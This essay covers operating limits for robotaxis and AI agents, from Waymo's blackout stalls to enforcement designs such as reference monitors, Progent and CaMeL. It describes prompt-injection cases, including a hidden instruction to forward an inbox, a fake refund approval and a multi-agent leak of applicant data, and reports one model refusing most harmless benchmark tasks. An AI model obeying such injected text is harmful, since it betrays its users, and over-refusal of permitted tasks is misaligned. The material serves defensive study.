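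Waymo also used a cruder limit by pausing service in whole cities. San Antonio had been paused since late April, Transport Topics reported, and Waymo paused other cities after the Atlanta storm. Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* lists six: Atlanta, Nashville and four cities in Texas, including San Antonio. A citywide pause is easy to enforce, but it also removes service from many dry streets, and it helps only if it starts early enough. AJC (2026) described an Atlanta rider whose 20-minute commute took two and a half hours because the car got stuck three times. In November, Waymo paused service in San Francisco after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

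### A blackout and 829 cars

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They could mostly handle each dark signal on its own.

Sometimes, however, a car asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to cross, then waited at the junction for an answer. Answers usually came promptly. Waymo (2026) reported to the California Public Utilities Commission that requests began to far exceed their usual level at about 5 pm, five hours after the first signals failed, and that answers took longer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

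Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car manually after the rest, at least 63 according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Waymo pointed out that the total includes stops for ordinary reasons, such as traffic, so it overstates the trouble at dark signals.

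Stopping to request help is a reasonable fallback for one car, but it relies on staff shared by the whole fleet. Suppose a company has 800 cars on the road, and each needs help from a remote worker 1% of the time. If the cars need help independently, about eight need it at any moment, and the chance that more than 20 do is below 1 in 10,000, so 20 workers would almost always be enough. If a blackout raises each car's need to 10% of the time, about 80 cars need help at once and the same 20 workers fall behind. Tests of single cars would not reveal this problem, because a car that requests help alone gets a quick reply.

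The Voice of San Francisco reported from a city hearing in March 2026 that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. The company declined to say at the hearing how many cars it has per remote operator, so outsiders can't work out how large a surge in requests for help it could handle.

SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. The fire crew that reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm had to move a Waymo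 that was blocking traffic there, although Waymo described the first few hours of the outage as free of notable problems at dark signals.

Bryant Walker Smith, a specialist in the law of automated driving, questions whether this fallback was adequate even for one car. Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car that simply pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3 of the automation scale, not level 4. Smith wants the industry's definition of a minimal risk condition to include a minimum standard. Smith also noticed that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam requires moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

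Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, blamed Waymo's management of its fleet more than the cars' software. He told Fortune that it was an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. Waymo did not cancel trips at once because it wanted riders to reach their destinations safely, which is a fair concern on a dark evening with gridlocked streets. But ending the service did not clear the roads either. The city received the most reports between 6 and 8 pm, after the suspension, because cars already out still had to return or park.

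Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also tell the whole fleet that a region has lost power. At the hearing, a Waymo director said that cars with this information "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This prevents the surge in requests, but by giving the cars more autonomy. Waymo introduced the confirmation requests early on as a precaution, and the 7,000 crossings are some evidence that it can now do without many of them.

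The change helps with blackouts but may do little in other emergencies that affect every car at once. An earthquake could block streets with rubble, and if it also took down the mobile network, remote workers couldn't help, however many there were. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Koopman argued that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis would cope with an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, called for federal rules on remote operations, including backup staff for catastrophic failures. Both thought companies should need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size, and San Francisco has asked for emergency planning requirements that increase with fleet size.

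Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's current rulemaking to address, because its cars had recognised dark signals in the vast majority of cases and it had already made improvements. That response is good as far as individual cars are concerned, but it leaves out the number of cars, which Waymo's declared domain doesn't mention. The same stop at the same junction can be harmless with ten cars in the area and block an ambulance with 829. A company could limit how many cars can wait for help at one time, but it would have to monitor that limit centrally, because no single car can tell how many others are stuck.

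## Describing limits for a general-purpose agent

Waymo's declared domain covers roads, speeds, hours and weather, which an inspector could check with simple tools, though it omits the number of cars. A shop that wants an AI agent to answer its customers has no such list. The agent's inputs are mostly language, and its tools may include anything a computer can run. If it is a general-purpose agent, meaning one built on a general model to plan and carry out open-ended tasks, even the task may be unknown until someone types it. This makes it much harder to satisfy the first premise of the argument for autonomy, that people can describe the situation well enough to test the system in it.

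### Why an agent is harder to describe than a car

Engineers can list most driving conditions by looking at roads and weather. An agent's surroundings are files, messages, web pages and other programs, and the most important facts about them are often social, such as who is asking and who has authorised the action. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes a design domain that covers authorisation and social context as well as physical layout. For example, a robot may be able to drive down a crowded hospital corridor at hours when hospital policy forbids it. The robot can check the time, but an agent asked to forward a medical record has to know whether the recipient is entitled to it, which no sensor can measure.

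A car's task is always driving, but people give an agent its task in words. "Sort out my trip to Lisbon" might mean looking up a train, or cancelling a hotel and paying the fee. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices and identifies eight assumptions behind them, all of which agents weaken. One assumption is that testers can sort behaviour into classes and test one example from each. In the paper's example, an agent proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas and also proposes, an hour before the main attack, reassigning the unit that screens it. Both proposals reassign a unit, so a tester might put them in the same class and test only the harmless one.

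An agent also acts in sequences, and each step affects what it encounters next. With 20 tools, a ten-step task allows 20¹⁰ (about 10 trillion) sequences of tools, not counting the inputs to each tool. The agent would never try most of these sequences, but testers can't tell in advance which of the rest matter.

Strangers write many of a general-purpose agent's inputs. Testers can choose the agent's tools, but they can't control what a web page or a customer's letter will contain. The agent may also treat that text as an instruction, a weakness called prompt injection. For example, a customer might end a complaint about a broken lamp by writing that the manager has approved a $900 refund. Richard and colleagues point out that checking the format of retrieved text does not show that it is safe to act on. Most road hazards aren't deliberate, but an agent with a public inbox faces deliberate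 threats, as a naval gun does, because anyone who wants the shop's money can keep trying new wordings.

Agents that choose their own sources are harder still to test. Richard and colleagues describe a system that monitors shipping and decides which sensors to query based on what information it is missing. If testers change one condition, the system may also query different sensors, so the testers cannot tell which change affected the result.

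The agent can also do far more than its job requires. A model that answers complaints about lamps can also write software, discuss medicines and draft contracts, and some customers will ask it to. A description of its job therefore has to exclude activities that nobody could list in full. A robotaxi's operating conditions don't have to exclude tasks such as giving legal advice, because the driving system can't do them.

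### Four proposed descriptions

Several researchers have nevertheless tried to adapt the car industry's approach. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposed an operational design domain for AI systems in general. The security company Trail of Bits published the paper in March 2023, and it appeared as a preprint in June 2026. Khlaaf argued that general models have too many possible uses for anyone to assess their safety without first defining the conditions they operate in. Khlaaf wanted a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a model, much as aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general.

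Khlaaf's domain has five categories: the field of application, the people involved, the part of the system through which harm could arise, protected characteristics such as age and race, and the assets at stake. Assessors work through the combinations and rate the severity and likelihood of each hazard. In one sample entry, a program may miss skin cancer on darker skin because its training data under-represent some groups.

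This is a good way to find hazards, but it doesn't determine whether a particular request falls inside the domain. Khlaaf lists 17 fields of application, including "Finance & Economics" and "Law", and a customer's request to dispute a bank charge could belong to either. Khlaaf expected organisations to refine the categories for their own work.

Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, offer a formal definition. Their "agent operational envelope" has five parts:

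*E* = ⟨Π, Σ, Φ, Γ, Λ⟩

Π is the set of permitted actions, Σ the permitted subject areas, Φ the safety properties that must always hold, and Γ the applicable regulations. Λ is the level of autonomy, from L0, where a person approves everything, to L3, where the agent acts and reports afterwards. An agent's run complies if every step uses a permitted action in a permitted subject area without breaking any safety property or regulation.

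In one example, an agent that looks for money laundering may flag a transaction, file two kinds of report or refer a case to a person, but it may not approve loans or execute trades. A program can check these permissions exactly. It is much harder to check one of the safety properties, which is that the agent must never tell a customer that it has reported them as suspicious. Even a message like "I can't discuss the review of your account" may let the customer work out that they have been reported.

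Tuan and Sanyal tested ways of writing test scenarios, not whether agents stay within an operating envelope. A language model wrote 1,800 scenarios for five combinations of industry and country, and the researchers checked these against a list of 125 regulatory requirements.

| What the model received | Requirements covered |
|---|---|
| A structured description of the industry's rules | 48% |
| Extracts from that description as plain text | 45% |
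| Only the agent's role and industry | 41% |
| Invented users and categories of scenario | 33% |

Only the difference between 48% and 33% was statistically significant, and the structured description did not help the scenarios detect planted faults. Tuan and Sanyal would require 95% coverage before certifying an agent, and even the best method fell far short of that. The same author designed both the description of the rules and the checklist, and Tuan founded the company that develops the platform.

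They also propose approving agents that pass at least 95% of their scenarios, which no agent in the pilot did. That would be a weak standard for some jobs. If the scenarios resembled real work, an agent that handled 200 cases a day could fail ten of them and still qualify. The mechanism that would block unapproved agents exists only as a design.

A description of an agent's limits can omit a condition that matters. In a trial at a Vietnamese bank, an agent that screened new customers processed 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a UN sanctions list because a rule for converting Vietnamese names dropped their accents. A list of permitted actions and subjects would not have excluded these cases, since screening names was the agent's job. The accents were an ordinary condition inside the domain, like the wet leaves in the robotaxi example.

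*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard profile for each agent that a bank uses. The profile states the agent's level of autonomy, its operational design domain, the actions it may and may not take, and the controls that contain it.

For the domain, they list 52 candidate use cases, including complaint handling, mortgage origination and margin calls, and they regard the list as open. Each use case also varies with the customers, the data, the cost of failure and the country, so the 52 for three groups of customers in five countries would already make 780 domains. Institutions would have to write these one at a time.

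The list of actions is shorter and more exact, with 12 classes graded mainly by how hard they are to undo. They range from reading data, through drafting text, to moving money and creating further agents. In one worked example, a coding agent may read code, run tests and propose changes, but may not merge or deploy them. The profile lasts one month, or until the model, tools or controls change materially. The profile can also be proved wrong, for instance if the agent's login permits an action that the profile prohibits.

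The September 2026 paper is a draft for comment, and nobody has yet carried out its five-phase programme. The first phase would test whether two institutions describe the same agent in the same words. This is a good test of whether the domain is well defined, because a description that two banks interpret differently lacks the objective boundaries that ISO requires for cars.

For military command, Richard and colleagues propose a "bounded mission envelope". Officials would trust an agent only in a stated role, such as advising or planning, and under stated assumptions. Testers would then sample scenarios from the declared conditions, as developers of self-driving cars do. Richard and colleagues did no testing of their own, and they concede that weather, road types and speeds are easier to state than the conditions of a contested operation, in which an enemy is also trying to mislead the agent.

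| Proposal | What it describes | What anyone has tried |
|---|---|---|
| Khlaaf: design domain for AI systems | One intended use and its hazards | Sample hazard entries only |
| Tuan and Sanyal: agent operational envelope | Permitted actions, subjects, safety properties, regulations and autonomy | Writing test scenarios, not certifying agents |
| Hsu and colleagues: reliability profile | Autonomy, use case, actions and controls | Worked examples only |
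| Richard and colleagues: bounded mission envelope | A military role and its assumptions | A review of existing testing methods |

### A refund agent

Suppose a shop lets an agent issue up to 200 refunds a day of at most $100 each, and the payment system refuses anything beyond that. The shop can then lose at most 200 × $100 = $20,000 a day through the agent's refunds. It can work out this limit without describing the customers' letters the agent will handle, because the limit holds even if the agent misreads every letter, customers trick it, or its developer replaces the underlying model.

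The shop could instead tell the agent to "handle only reasonable complaints", but nobody could calculate a figure from that instruction. Suppose two experienced managers review the same complaints and disagree on 10% of them. If the agent receives 200 complaints a day, 20 will have no agreed answer for a tester to mark the agent against. The instruction also doesn't limit the refund for a complaint the agent considers reasonable.

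If the shop runs five copies of the agent and each keeps its own count, a $20,000 daily limit lets them lose $100,000 a day together. The shop may also want a monthly limit, since $20,000 a day comes to $7.3 million a year if nobody notices. The daily limit covers only refunds. If the agent can also send email, it might reveal a customer's address or promise someone $5,000, and the payment system would count neither.

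### Exact limits and vague ones

Limits on an agent's effects can be exact even where limits on its subject matter are vague. A payment system can count dollars and refunds regardless of why the agent issued them, but someone has to understand a complaint to decide whether it is reasonable.

Designers can make some limits on subject matter exact by tying them to records. A shop, for example, could let its agent refund only orders in its database from the past 30 days. This rule is easy to check, but it isn't the same as limiting the agent to reasonable complaints. It would exclude a customer whose sofa collapses on day 31, who may have a good complaint, and could allow a refund to someone who lies about a three-day-old order.

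Sometimes an agent has to start working on a case to find out whether it is in scope. Hsu and colleagues describe an agent that reviews alerts about possible money laundering. It may investigate customers who seem to be splitting up deposits to avoid attention, but sanctions evasion is out of scope. The agent might be halfway through investigating an alert about split deposits before it discovers that the case involves sanctions. By contrast, its read-only access to customer data is an exact limit that applies whatever the alert involves.

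Some effects can't be counted. A shop can limit an agent to 200 emails a day, but one email that gives the wrong dose of a medicine could kill someone. Limits on effects work best when the harm adds up in units that a computer records, such as money, and less well when it depends on what the agent writes.

An exact limit also changes what people have to test. To check the refund limits, testers can try refunds of $100.00 and $100.01, the 200th and 201st refunds of the day, two requests at the same instant, and requests just before and after midnight. A few dozen tests might be enough. To test how well the agent judges complaints, they would need people to mark its answers to thousands of real letters, and the results could go out of date once fraudsters found wording that fooled it.

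So the first premise can hold for the claim that the agent will lose no more than $20,000 a day through refunds, even though it holds only roughly for the claim that the agent will make good decisions. The case for autonomy then depends more on the fourth premise, that the worst harm that could occur in the situation is tolerable. A large retailer might accept a loss of $20,000, but the same loss could ruin a corner shop.

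### Narrow authority and broad reasoning

Defining an agent's operating conditions narrowly may seem to remove the reason for using a general-purpose agent. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes general-purpose agents, which have broadly useful tools for open-ended tasks, from domain-specific agents, which have only the tools for a fixed set of tasks. For example, an airline's customer service agent might be able to look up tickets and issue refunds but not browse the internet or run programs. A sceptic could say that the airline might as well use a web form, which is cheaper and can't be persuaded to break the airline's rules.

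Tight limits leave more work for staff. Suppose the shop receives 150 refund requests a day, half of them for $25 or less, 90% for $100 or less and 98% for $500 or less. The shop keeps its limit of 200 refunds a day and sends any request above the maximum refund to its staff.

| Maximum refund | Requests for staff each day | Most the agent can lose in a day |
|---|---|---|
| $25 | 75 | $5,000 |
| $100 | 15 | $20,000 |
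| $500 | 3 | $100,000 |

The shop can improve this trade-off by also limiting the day's total. If genuine refunds have never exceeded $8,000 in a day, the shop can let the agent pay refunds of up to $500 each and stop it once it has paid out $8,000 that day. Staff then handle only three large requests a day, and the worst possible loss is smaller than with a $100 maximum and no limit on the total. But if a fraudster uses up the $8,000 by noon, honest customers have to wait for a person or for the next day.

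The better reply to the sceptic is that an agent's authority can be narrow while its reasoning stays broad. A customer might send a rambling letter in Portuguese with a photograph of a broken mug and the wrong order number. The agent can translate the letter, work out which order the customer means, notice that a replacement is already on its way and explain this politely. Yet it may only be able to reply, refund up to $100 or refer the case to a person. A web form can offer the same refund but can't do the work that leads up to it. Similarly, the coding agent described by Hsu and colleagues can use all of the model's knowledge of software to write a change, but it can't merge that change.

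This reply is weaker when an agent is valuable because it chooses actions that nobody anticipated. An engineer who asks an agent to find out why a server keeps crashing may want it to run whatever programs it needs. "Run a program" is a single entry on a list of tools, but a program can delete files, send messages or rent more servers, so someone reading the list may learn very little about what the agent can do.

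Hsu and colleagues face this difficulty with platforms on which bank employees build their own agents. The payments company Stripe has one that connects to more than a thousand skills and tools, and the available tools can change from one session to the next. Hsu and colleagues conclude that a single profile for such a platform would be too broad to be useful. They propose instead a ceiling that would set the maximum autonomy, block some classes of action in software and keep each session from accessing data it isn't authorised to use. The ceiling specifies what no agent on the platform can do, but not how well any agent works. It doesn't describe the task, but it may be the most that anyone can state exactly about an open-ended agent.

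Narrow authority can also be misleading if people act on whatever the agent produces. Hsu and colleagues consider the actions of a fully autonomous agent that only reads data less risky than those of an assistant that drafts a bank transfer for one-click approval. They would also classify an agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest if the logs show that staff approve its drafts by reflex. The shop's $100 limit on the agent's own refunds therefore offers little protection if employees approve every larger refund it recommends.

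### "Intended purpose" in EU law

The EU's AI Act already requires a kind of written scope, which it calls a system's "intended purpose". This is the use that the provider (roughly, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market) intends, including the setting and conditions, as described in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. As with a car's operational design domain, the company writes the description and the authorities judge the system against it. The intended purpose also helps determine whether a system counts as high-risk and must meet stricter requirements, as systems for selecting job applicants generally must.

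The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how this applies to systems with many uses. Suppose a company advertises an office agent for any task, and a customer could easily use it to rank job applicants. If the company's documents don't consistently limit the agent's use or exclude high-risk uses, the guidelines count those uses as part of its intended purpose. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service isn't enough if the company's advertising or examples promote it. The Commission published the draft for comment on 19 May 2026, and even the final guidelines will not be binding.

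The law also covers customers who use the agent outside its intended purpose. If the company has genuinely excluded recruitment and an employer adapts the agent to rank job applicants anyway, the employer can take on the legal duties of a provider. This changes who is responsible but does not stop the agent, whereas a robotaxi that leaves its operating domain should switch to a fallback.

Defining limits by intended purpose works much better for a product with one job than for a general-purpose model, whose makers can't foresee most of its uses. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide updated in October 2026, the law regulates AI systems by their risks but general-purpose models by their capabilities. A model's developer is therefore responsible for what the model can do, and a company that builds an agent on it for the uses the company intends. Those uses are defined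 by subject, so their limits are as vague as those of "reasonable complaints". An agent that summarises CVs for a manager may be doing clerical work, but if it puts the best candidates first, it is closer to selecting applicants.

The stated purpose also reveals little about the harm an agent could do. "Customer service" describes both an agent that can refund $100 and one that can close any customer's account. A company could add such limits to its description, since the definition includes the conditions of use, but the description alone would not enforce them. An office agent whose documentation rules out recruitment can still rank job applications that someone uploads, unless the software prevents it.

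## Enforcing limits on a general-purpose agent

To satisfy the third premise of the argument for autonomy, an agent must act only inside its situation, or detect that it has left and fall back safely. A company can try to ensure this by shaping the model's behaviour with instructions, training and classifiers that detect misuse. These limits have some chance of failing each time the model acts. The company can also route the agent's actions through an enforcement point, a component outside the model that can refuse them. Permissions, isolated machines, lists of approved websites and spending caps all work this way. They hold for every action that passes through them, however the model behaves.

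### Limits that depend on the model's behaviour

Suppose a company director lets an AI assistant, built on a general-purpose model, read and send her email. Its instructions forbid it to share confidential messages with outsiders. A stranger sends her an email containing a hidden instruction to forward the inbox. Only the model's training and instructions prevent the assistant from obeying.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) cites a test with 272,000 attacks of this kind in which each of 13 leading models sometimes complied, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. At 0.5%, an attacker who makes 600 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). At 8.5%, 34 attempts give the same chance. Real attempts aren't independent, since a wording that fails once will probably fail again, but an attacker can change the wording.

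Some models do better on standard benchmarks. AgentDojo is a set of everyday tasks in mail, banking, travel and messaging, with hostile instructions hidden in the material the agent reads. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) adapted it to teams of agents and ran 949 attacks against each of five models. Without outside protection, 36.1% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none succeeded against GPT-5.5. By the rule of three, 949 clean trials are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 0.3%, and this bound applies only to attacks like those in the benchmark. Models can also be too cautious. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks.

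Adding a classifier may not help. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) tested three programs that detect injected instructions and found them ineffective on AgentDojo, where they missed many injections and raised many false alarms. Dai and colleagues reject prompting as a safeguard for operations such as logistics, arguing that prompts are not enforceable constraints. Training and instructions are still worth having because they affect things no simple checker can recognise, such as whether a reply is rude or misleading.

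### The reference monitor

The standard account of what an enforcement point must be like is over fifty years old. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and had to assume that one of them might write programs to get at the others' files. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a "reference monitor", which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. The mechanism must meet three requirements:

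1. Every attempt goes through it.
2. Nobody can tamper with it.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson showed how a system of the time failed these requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs called on the operating system for input and output, and the operating system ran with that check suspended. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor would not have solved the problem, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify.

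A $100 cap on an agent's refunds can meet all three requirements, since the code that checks each refund is only a few lines long. But the cap protects the shop only if the agent has no other way to pay people. If it can also issue gift vouchers or log in to the shop's bank account, it can make payments that the code doesn't check. The agent must also be unable to edit the file that stores the limit, which is a concern for a coding agent that runs programs on the machine where its permissions are stored.

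Some companies might prefer to have a second language model review the agent's actions. This reviewer can run outside the agent and see every action, but it fails the third requirement because nobody can analyse a large model completely. It may catch many mistakes, but it enforces the limit only with some probability.

Testing cannot make up for a monitor that is too large to analyse. Anderson points out that when a team tries to break into a system to find its flaws and fails, its sponsors still do not know whether the system is secure, though he knew of no team that had failed. The reference monitor also depends on correctly identifying who makes each request. If an agent works under its owner's login, its requests look the same as the owner's to the payment system, which may then apply the owner's higher limits.

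### What a monitor can enforce

Even a perfect monitor cannot enforce every rule. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considered mechanisms that watch a program step by step and halt it when its next step would break a rule. They have information about what the program has done so far, but not about what it will do later or what it would have done in other circumstances. Schneider proved that any rule they enforce must therefore have three features. Whether a run of the program breaks the rule must depend on that run alone. Once a run has broken the rule, no later step can undo the violation. And every violation must be detectable after a finite number of steps.

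Computer scientists call such rules safety properties, and sum them up as "nothing bad happens". "The agent never refunds more than $100" is a safety property. "The agent eventually answers every customer" is not, because a customer who is still waiting might yet get an answer. A monitor can stop an agent from doing the wrong thing but can't make it do its job. It also can't enforce some safety properties, such as "No customer waits more than an hour", because it can't stop time from passing.

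The director has allowed her assistant to read and send mail. Neither action is a problem alone, but together they can leak a secret. Schneider's first example of an enforceable rule would prevent this. The monitor starts in a state that allows the program to send messages, and moves to a state that blocks all sending once the program reads a file. Applied to the assistant, this rule would stop it from leaking any message it has read, but would also stop it from replying to any.

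The director wants no secret to reach an outsider, which is not a safety property. Suppose her inbox contains a confidential message about a meeting on Tuesday to sell the company. A rival writes to ask if she is free that day, and the assistant answers, "Sorry, no." The answer gives something away if the assistant would have said yes without the secret meeting, but it reveals nothing if she is always busy on Tuesdays. To tell these cases apart, the monitor would have to compare the run with one that never took place.

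Monitors meant to stop leaks therefore enforce a stricter rule than the one people want, so they block some harmless actions. They can also miss leaks if their designers overlook a way of sending information. For the assistant, "sending" has to include email, calendar invitations, shared documents and requests to websites. Schneider warned that some ways to send a message might be buried deep in the system.

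### Permission policies

The simplest designs check each tool call against a list of rules. Progent, by Shi and colleagues, also changes the rules as the task proceeds. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice.

At first the agent may only search for that email. One item on the list in the email is to post a summary of recent mail to the user's account on Slack, a messaging service. A language model then proposes new rules that let the agent read mail, look up the account and post to Slack. A separate program, a logical solver, compares these with the old rules and finds that they allow more, so they need approval. Once the agent has found the right account, the model proposes restricting posts to it. This change allows less, so it takes effect automatically. One of the emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger.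 No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the action. Even if the instruction had led the model to propose a rule allowing it, the solver would have flagged the change for approval.

On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents completed about as many tasks as before. In these tests, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every proposed expansion to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so a reviewer would not have been overwhelmed.

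The solver compares rules exactly, but a language model writes those rules, including the first set. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when they write them by hand. Each rule also applies to only one call at a time. The rule for Slack restricts who receives a post but allows any text, so the agent could still post a secret there.

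Muruaga's design records what the agent has done in the current session and blocks any action that would complete a forbidden pair, such as reading confidential data and then sending something outside. This is close to Schneider's example, with finer categories. On the InjecAgent benchmark, Muruaga's design blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. When Muruaga removed a single pair from the rules, 39.9% of the attempts succeeded.

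Muruaga also tested the design as if the attacker had full control of the model, by inserting the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's work on AgentDojo. Attempts to send data or money out, which had succeeded 75% to 100% of the time, all failed. The success rate of attacks that altered something, such as a calendar or a scheduled payment, fell from 90.5% to 12.1%.

Forbidding pairs of actions is not always enough. An agent might read a secret, write it into a file and send the file to a colleague, so Muruaga added rules for longer sequences. The record covers only one session, so an agent can still read a secret in one session and send it in the next. Some tasks also require both actions in a forbidden pair. The user can lift the rule for a session by declaring a task that explicitly includes both, but a director who asks her assistant to read and answer her mail would have to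 do this every day.

### Tracking where information goes

Information-flow designs follow the data instead of the actions. The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025 and *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes in detail. Suppose the director asks her assistant to find the date in Priya's last email and send it to Sam. CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

1. A privileged model, which sees the request but not the email, writes a short program: fetch the email, extract the date, send it to Sam.
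2. An interpreter runs the program and attaches to every value a record of where it came from and who may read it.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the date.
4. Before each tool call, a policy checks the records and allows or denies the call.

If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox, the quarantined model may return nonsense instead of a date, but it can't add a step to the program. If the date came from a document that Sam isn't allowed to read, the policy can stop the message. An attacker can still influence which of the program's existing branches the interpreter follows.

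CaMeL gains this protection by planning before it reads. This works when the steps of a request are clear from the start, but it works badly for Alice's to-do list, because the privileged model never sees the list and can't plan for the tasks on it. Progent can handle the to-do list, but somebody has to approve the wider permissions.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that protecting each agent in a team with CaMeL does not protect the team as a whole. In their demonstration, a coordinating agent collected data on job applicants, which contained a hidden instruction, from one agent and passed a summary to another to send on. The coordinator treated the summary as untrusted, but the receiving agent treated the coordinator's whole message as an order from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate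 channels.

Attacks on these teams succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL, averaged over the five models. Peters-Gill and colleagues left out the policies of the fourth step, so these results come from separating plans from data. A full set of policies might block more leaks but also more tasks.

### The price in lost tasks

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance on AgentDojo as comparable to that of unprotected agents. But on a separate benchmark of professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues later found that CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average.

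*SPA* (2026) used AgentDojo to test a related design that plans first and then checks the flow of information. Without the flow checks, four of 949 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 53.0% of its tasks. With them, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed 29.0% of its tasks. The checks stopped about half of all runs, typically because a plan used text from an untrusted source as an input to a more trusted tool, something legitimate tasks often require.

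| Design | Successful attacks | Tasks lost |
|---|---|---|
| Progent (Shi and colleagues) | 39.9% to 1.0% | Almost none |
| Forbidden combinations (Muruaga) | Sending data or money out: 75–100% to 0% | 8.6 points with a person approving some actions, 13.9 without |
| CaMeL on each agent (Peters-Gill and colleagues) | 12.9% to 0.2% | 21.6 points |
| Multi-CaMeL (Peters-Gill and colleagues) | 12.9% to 0% | 24.8 points |
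| Flow checks (*SPA*) | 0.4% to 0% | 24 points |

The rows come from different models and tests, so they can't be used to rank the designs, but they suggest that stopping the last few attacks can be expensive. Suppose a completed task is worth $5 and one task in 1,000 contains an attack. Losing 24 percentage points of task completion costs $1.20 per task. If 0.4% of attacks would otherwise succeed, the flow checks pay for themselves only if a successful attack does at least $300,000 of damage. A bank might accept that cost, but a shop probably wouldn't. Attackers could raise the 0.4% by finding better wordings, which would strengthen the case for flow checks because they don't depend on wording.

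The losses have several causes. Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute CaMeL's losses to the agent having to fix its plans in advance, and some of multi-CaMeL's to limits on what agents may pass to one another. Designs that label sensitive information are also prone to what security researchers call label creep. Once an agent has handled something sensitive, the system must assume that everything it produces afterwards may be sensitive too. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated label creep on thousands of artificial tasks divided among several agents, without using any language models. Labels spread further when agents had to pass data through intermediaries, because each intermediary became sensitive as well. Dividing a task among more agents reduced the spread but added connections to monitor. If every agent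 is linked directly to every other, five agents have 10 links and 20 agents have 190.

Gregory and colleagues conclude that arranging the agents well can reduce label creep but cannot prevent it. Eventually, somebody has to decide that a piece of information is safe to release. If a person decides, that action needs human approval again. A language model could decide instead, but then the limit would again depend on the model's behaviour. Sometimes it is easier to give the agent less information that it could leak. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes one design that restricts the private data supplied to a conversation. The director could keep messages about the sale of the company in a mailbox that her assistant can't open.

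### When a simpler system takes over

A fallback can do more than refuse an action. For flight controllers that are too complex to verify, aviation engineers use run-time assurance, in which a monitor watches the aircraft while the complex controller flies it. If the aircraft gets close to a dangerous state, a much simpler controller that engineers have checked thoroughly takes over and flies it back to safety. Some F-16 fighters carry a similar system to guard against pilots' mistakes. When it calculates that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it levels the wings, pulls up and returns control to the pilot.

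The monitor has to act while recovery is still possible. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 100 m/s and the simple controller can produce an upward acceleration of 40 m/s². Stopping the descent takes 100² / (2 × 40) = 125 m. If the system also needs a second to react, the aircraft descends another 100 m, so the takeover must start at least 225 m above the ground. Above that height, the safety argument holds no matter how unpredictable the complex controller is.

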